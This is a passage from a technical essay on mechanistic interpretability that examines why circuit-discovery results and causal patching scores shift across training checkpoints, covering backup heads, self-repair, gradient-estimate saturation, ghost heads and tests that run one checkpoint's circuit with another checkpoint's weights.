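| A | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.052 |

The first circuit contains A and B and the second contains A and C, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33, although the scores barely changed. A weighted version compares the scores directly:

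weighted overlap = (sum of the smaller score for each edge) / (sum of the larger score for each edge)

This gives 0.996/1.004, or 0.99. Scores can grow throughout training, so the researcher should first take absolute values and divide each list by its total.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence that borderline edges cause much of the variation in real circuits. They used EAP-IG to rank the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition. Depending on the model, 59–84% of these edges fell below the cutoff that would give a circuit of the same size.

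Weighted overlap has the opposite weakness, because one large edge can keep it high even when many smaller ones change. If two new edges replaced B and C, the weighted overlap of the three-edge lists would still be 0.82, while their Jaccard similarity would be 0.20. The rank correlation Sun used is another option. Restricting it to edges that rank near the top at either checkpoint keeps negligible edges from dominating it.

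### A stable core with unstable edges around it

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism is unstable. Méloux and colleagues point out that their measure treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by changing edges. They varied many settings on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and the resulting 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, but only a few appeared in more than 80%.

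Bayat Makou and colleagues found stronger evidence for a core in their copying task. Of the edges that ACDC selected for all five conditions, 57–82% appeared in all three prompt samples, compared with about 1% of the edges it selected for a single condition. Circuits also worked about as well on another sample's prompts as on their own, with 99.0–101.7% of the accuracy.

A core limited to edges selected for all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges selected for at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear every time is too strict when the search is noisy, because an edge with a 90% chance of selection in each search has only a 35% chance of appearing in all of ten independent searches.

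The core also has to work when only its own edges remain intact. A looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with an edge in the core. Keeping these extra edges raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so the looser test can make an incomplete core look sufficient.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In these models, circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, close to the 0.141 expected from size alone. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

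Mahale disputes the idea that different circuits are usually interchangeable. Two of the GPT-2 circuits either both succeeded or both failed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.015. The smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, though, and circuits that are close to guessing will agree mostly by chance. Among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, agreement rose to 92% while kappa stayed below 0.05. Their few errors fell on different prompts, but they solved most of the same ones. Mahale also varied the settings. A study of checkpoints would hold them fixed, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did when comparing samples.

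A researcher could look for a stable core across training by taking the edges that the search selects in at least 80% of samples at both checkpoints, then testing them on new prompts with everything else corrupted. If these edges retain nearly all of each full circuit's performance, most of the other differences probably come from edges that can replace one another. Otherwise, the researcher could build a separate core for each checkpoint and run both cores with both sets of weights. The mechanism is more likely to have changed if each core works well only with the weights it came from, and if cores from different prompt samples at the same checkpoint are still interchangeable.

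## When do causal scores change although the mechanism does not?

Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but some score differences between checkpoints remain however many prompts a researcher uses. These differences are reproducible, yet the component under test may not have changed. A head's score also depends on whether other heads can replace it, how well a gradient approximates a full patch, and how close the model's answers are to a tie, all of which can change during training.

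### When a backup head forms

Suppose head A adds 2 logits to the logit difference at every checkpoint and other components add 1, so the total is always 3. A second head, B, writes nothing while A's signal is present. If a researcher ablates A, B adds b logits in its place, and b grows during training:

| Backup strength b | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after ablating A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
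| Drop after ablating B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after ablating both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A's score falls by 80%, although A does the same thing in the intact model at every checkpoint. A search that keeps heads with an effect above 0.5 would drop A at the last checkpoint and never find B.

A researcher can plot, without ablation, the head's direct contribution, which is the amount it adds to the logit difference through the readout. Here A's direct contribution is 2.0 at every checkpoint. If the direct contribution stays flat while the ablation score falls, a backup is a likely explanation. This check works only for heads that write directly to the output. S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so their direct contribution is small even when the model depends on them heavily.

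### Self-repair in finished models

GPT-2 small behaves much like this example. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed its three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference on IOI fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

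Backup heads explain only part of the self-repair on this task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. Without the name movers' signal, these two heads attend to that name less, so they suppress it less. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also reports self-repair in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another.

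*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the size of the repair for the same head varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeds the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improves the prediction. Averaging over prompts hides this variation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out where the missing damage goes. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name in six finished Pythia models, and split the result into

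loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − change in normalisation

They chose the ablations so that each removed about 0.8 logits. These are the results for three of the models, in logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Suppression released | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
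| Response of other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Response of MLP blocks | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Change in normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss at the output | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The heads' own contributions are nearly equal in all three cases. But if these were checkpoints of one model, a plot of the ablation scores would show heads that start out slightly harmful and become important.

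### Does self-repair grow during training?

No one seems to have published measurements of self-repair across pretraining checkpoints. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that self-repair might develop because it helps during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a model that can compensate would have an advantage, even if the ability is useless after training.

Gupta and colleagues provide the closest pretraining evidence. They measured how strongly suppression heads lower the correct name's logit at ten checkpoints in each of four Pythia models. Suppression sometimes rose throughout a period, sometimes levelled off or declined after an earlier rise, and sometimes stayed weak. When suppression is stronger, there is more of it to release after an ablation, so these changes could alter the scores of name movers. But suppression strength is a poor proxy for total repair.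 In the fully trained Pythia-1B, releasing suppression restored nothing, while other heads restored more than the ablation had removed.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and tracked self-repair, which they estimated as how much other components made up for the loss of head 9.9, a name mover. Self-repair grew roughly linearly until it changed abruptly. They suggest that dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but they didn't test either explanation.

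Part of the growth may come from the scale of the logits. The model's logit difference rose from 6.3 after one epoch to 26.8 after 100, and their formula measures self-repair in raw logits. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) supports this concern by arguing that the intact model already has the capacity to compensate, as a fixed coefficient, and that zero, mean and corrupted-prompt ablations trigger different amounts of compensation. With a coefficient of 0.4, removing 1 logit would bring back 0.4, and removing 3 would bring back 1.2. The repair triples although the capacity is the same, so a study of training should also report repair as a share of the contribution removed.

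### Removing heads together

Joint ablation removes a group of heads at once. Comparing the result with the heads' separate effects shows how they are related:

interaction = drop after removing both − (drop after removing A + drop after removing B)

In the opening example, the interaction rises from 0 to 1.6 as the backup forms. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A negative interaction suggests that the heads work in sequence. If A passes B a signal that adds 2 logits, and the signal depends on both heads, removing either head or both lowers the output by 2 logits. The interaction is then 2 − (2 + 2) = −2.

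Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads at 154 checkpoints would take about 1.6 million passes. Gong and colleagues' method needs far fewer. It removes a chosen primary set, such as the name movers, and measures how much the effect of every other head grows:

growth = effect of removing the head after the primary set has gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The researchers measure each effect by how much the output probabilities change. GPT-2 small has 141 heads outside the primary set, so this takes 284 passes per checkpoint, or about 44,000 for a whole training run. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather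 than to damage in general.

The researcher still has to supply the primary set, and has to choose it again at each checkpoint if the leading heads change. The correct token's logit can also change without changing the model's probabilities. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that removing nine early heads from Pythia-1B raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.05, while the correct token's logit changed about 25 times as much. The paper interprets this as redundancy in later layers, but lowering every logit equally would produce the same pattern. Comparing the correct token's logit with those of its competitors would rule that out.

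Large groups of heads are hard to control for. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads, which destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study. Removing a control group of 443 of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. A second control matched the number of heads in each layer, but the original group held more than half the heads in 17 layers, so the control had to reuse 222 of the original group's heads. Removing it destroyed 90.5% of the effect. Neither control gives a clean comparison, because the first differs from the original group in depth and the second shares half its heads.

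Holding backups at their normal outputs tests more directly whether they cause the repair. When Gupta and colleagues held both the suppression heads and the main responding heads fixed, the loss in Pythia-410M rose from −0.07 to 0.73, close to the contribution of 0.80 they had removed. In Pythia-2.8B it reached 1.77, twice the contribution removed. Holding a head fixed also changes the input to everything after it, so the extra loss can exceed the repair the researcher wanted to block.

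### Gradient errors that change during training

EAP tends to miss heads with saturated attention, and this error grows as attention sharpens, which can distort the shape of a curve. The table extends the earlier sigmoid example to a head whose attention-score difference a increases during training. The corrupted prompt always reverses the sign of a, and the entries are the sizes of the patch's effect on the attention weight:

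| Difference a on the clean prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The true effect rises steadily, while EAP's estimate rises slightly and then falls almost to zero, so the head seems to lose importance just as it becomes most selective. The same numbers apply to a saturating output if the metric is the probability of one of two possible answers and a is the logit difference. EAP will then underestimate the effects of patches more and more as the model becomes confident. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids saturation at the output but not inside attention heads.

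EAP-IG stays accurate in this example, but in a real model its accuracy can also change during training, so it needs checking at more than one checkpoint. At five checkpoints spread over the run, for example, a researcher could patch these edges exactly:

1. The 200 edges with the highest estimated scores. If the estimates average 95% of the exact effects at one checkpoint and 50% at another, a fall in the estimated scores between them may be an error.
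2. 300 edges chosen at random from the rest, with 100 each from the inputs to queries, keys and values. A large exact effect here means that the estimate missed an edge, and saturation should cause more misses among queries and keys.

This takes about 2,500 passes. The first test can reveal inflated scores but not missed edges, and the second is weak if missed edges are rare. Finding none among 300 random edges suggests that fewer than about 1% of the remaining edges were missed, but 1% of 30,000 is 300, which could be more than the whole circuit. Exactly patching all 156 heads and MLP blocks at the same five checkpoints takes only 780 more passes and can reveal an important component whose edges all have low estimates.

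Exact patching doesn't solve the problem of dormant backups, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model has no effect to measure. In Gong and colleagues' test, EAP-IG ranked a backup above another head 58% of the time, and exact ablation of single heads did so only 60% of the time. Comparing AtP\* scores from before and after removing the name movers raised the figure to 94%, so gradients can find backups if they are computed in both conditions.

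### Ghost heads and new training phases

Developers often change the data or the objective partway through training, and scores can change sharply at that point. The 2026 paper *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training on different data, and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. On arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) stopped improving during pretraining. The share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) lagged far behind.

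A gap like this can arise even if no mechanism is missing. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (pass@1), it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). Raising pass@1 to 60% would therefore increase pass@32 by only about three percentage points.

The paper scored components with two kinds of patching. Roughly, a greedy score is high if the patch makes the right answer the model's top choice, and a distributional score is high if the patch substantially changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The two scores agreed on most components, but certain attention heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, had a high greedy score but a distributional score close to zero. Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed, and their number fell within each phase. By the end of mid-training, the effects were concentrated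 in a few heads on which both scores agreed. The pattern also appeared in three model families.

A near-tie can produce such a head without any change in the head itself. Suppose a patch always adds 0.1 to the logit difference between two answers:

| Logit difference before the patch | −0.05 | −3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference after the patch | 0.05 | −2.90 |
| Probability of the right answer | 48.8% → 51.2% | 4.7% → 5.2% |
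| Top choice changes | Yes | No |

Greedy patching gives the head full credit in the first case and none in the second. If a new phase brings many answers close to a tie, ghost heads could appear across the model and then disappear as the ties resolve. This is only a possible explanation for the results on OLMo 3. Plotting each head's effect on the logit difference alongside the share of prompts near a tie would test it.

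RL-Zero produced no new ghost heads, which suggests that they do not follow every change of objective. Its change of objective was much bigger than that of mid-training, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers while mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token. RL-Zero improved pass@1 but left pass@32 unchanged, and two further tests indicated a diffuse shift across the whole model rather than a reorganisation of individual circuits. A circuit search could therefore find almost the same edges before and after a large gain in accuracy.

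### Why did IOI necessity fall in OLMo 2?

In Li and Subramani's study, the necessity of OLMo-2-1B's IOI circuit fell sharply after annealing. Since necessity depends on the random control as well as the circuit, several kinds of change could lower it:

| Explanation | What a researcher should find after annealing |
|---|---|
| Other components now act as backups | Removing the circuit does less damage, unless the researcher holds the backups at their normal outputs |
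| The control does more damage | Removing the circuit is as harmful as before, but removing random components is more harmful |
| Prompts share fewer components | Removing the shared circuit does less damage, but removing each prompt's own circuit is as harmful as before |
| The model uses a new mechanism | The old circuit no longer works with the new weights, and a newly found one does |

The first step is to plot accuracy without the circuit and accuracy without the control as separate curves, which requires no new experiments. The control is especially suspect because the model has only 16 MLP blocks. If a circuit contains nine of them, the remaining seven are too few for a separate control with the same composition. Repeating the test with many random controls, and replacing activations with their means instead of zeros, would show how much the result depends on the choice of control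 and replacement value.

Some evidence also suggests that shared circuits can omit features that matter for individual prompts. Li and Subramani analysed Gemma-2-2B using features, which are directions in its activations found by a separately trained network. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The shared features probably encode the sentence template, while those that identify the name differ between prompts.

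Something similar may have happened in OLMo 2, since reuse on IOI fell to 7% after annealing. A smaller shared circuit is therefore the best-supported of the four explanations, but the evidence comes from a different model and a different kind of component. More than one of the explanations could also be true.

### Running one checkpoint's circuit with another's weights

The most direct way to test for a new mechanism is to take the edges found at checkpoint s and run that circuit with the weights from checkpoint t. Let F(s, t) be its faithfulness there. The clean and corrupted scores and the replacement activations must all come from checkpoint t. The loss from using the older or newer edges is then

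shortfall(s, t) = F(t, t) − F(s, t)

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses the same comparison for variants of a task within one model. It evaluates both circuits on the same test prompts and counts a shortfall in faithfulness only if it exceeds a noise floor, which is how much faithfulness varies when nothing has changed. A researcher can estimate this floor at checkpoint t by finding several circuits there, each from a separate sample of prompts, and comparing their faithfulness at t.

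Here is an invented result for four checkpoints, using circuits of equal size:

| Edges found at | Weights at 10B tokens | 50B | 150B | 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B tokens | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 150B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 300B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first two circuits work with each other's weights, and so do the last two, but no circuit from one pair works with weights from the other pair. This suggests that training replaced the model's mechanism between 50 and 150 billion tokens.

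If every entry were about 0.85, the researcher would also need to compare the circuits' edges. High overlap would mean that the circuit had persisted. Low overlap would mean that the search had found different edges that work equally well, so the apparent turnover would not be evidence of a new mechanism. If early circuits failed with late weights but late circuits worked with early weights, the model might have added parts to an existing mechanism.

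A change in circuit size alone can also produce low overlap. In Yao and colleagues' study of Pythia-1B, the set of neurons needed for agreement halved between steps 8,000 and 18,000. But all 21 neurons in the smaller set were already in the larger one, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

Chhabra and colleagues ran one row of such a table when they tested the original IOI circuit of GPT-2 small with fine-tuned weights. They report how far its logit difference was from that of a newly found circuit. If the original circuit always scored lower, the results were:

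| Epochs of fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6.3 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| Newly found circuit | 6.2 | 11.5 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| Original circuit | 5.0 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Original circuit's share of the full model | 79% | 80% | 89% | 98% |

The original circuit kept working throughout, even though the researchers found additional components at each stage. They didn't run the later circuits with the original weights, so we can't tell from this row whether the newer components would have worked before fine-tuning.

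The full table for all 154 Pythia checkpoints takes 23,716 evaluations per task, about as many passes as exact patching of every head and MLP block requires. The researcher can load each checkpoint once and run every circuit on it. The results also need two controls, random circuits of the same size and circuits for an unrelated task.

Columns for immature checkpoints are as unreliable as other normalised scores from those checkpoints. In one task variant in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, an empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, and the noise floor was about 122 percentage points.

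A high score can also come from a mechanism that the model no longer uses. If an old mechanism remains as a backup, its circuit will still work when the researcher corrupts everything else. Removing that circuit from the intact model would do little damage, so each score needs an ablation result as well. Even with both results, a researcher can't detect a component that changes its role within the same circuit. After three epochs of fine-tuning, head 10.10 in GPT-2 small changed from a backup into a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The original circuit already included this head, so the same set of heads could remain faithful despite the change.
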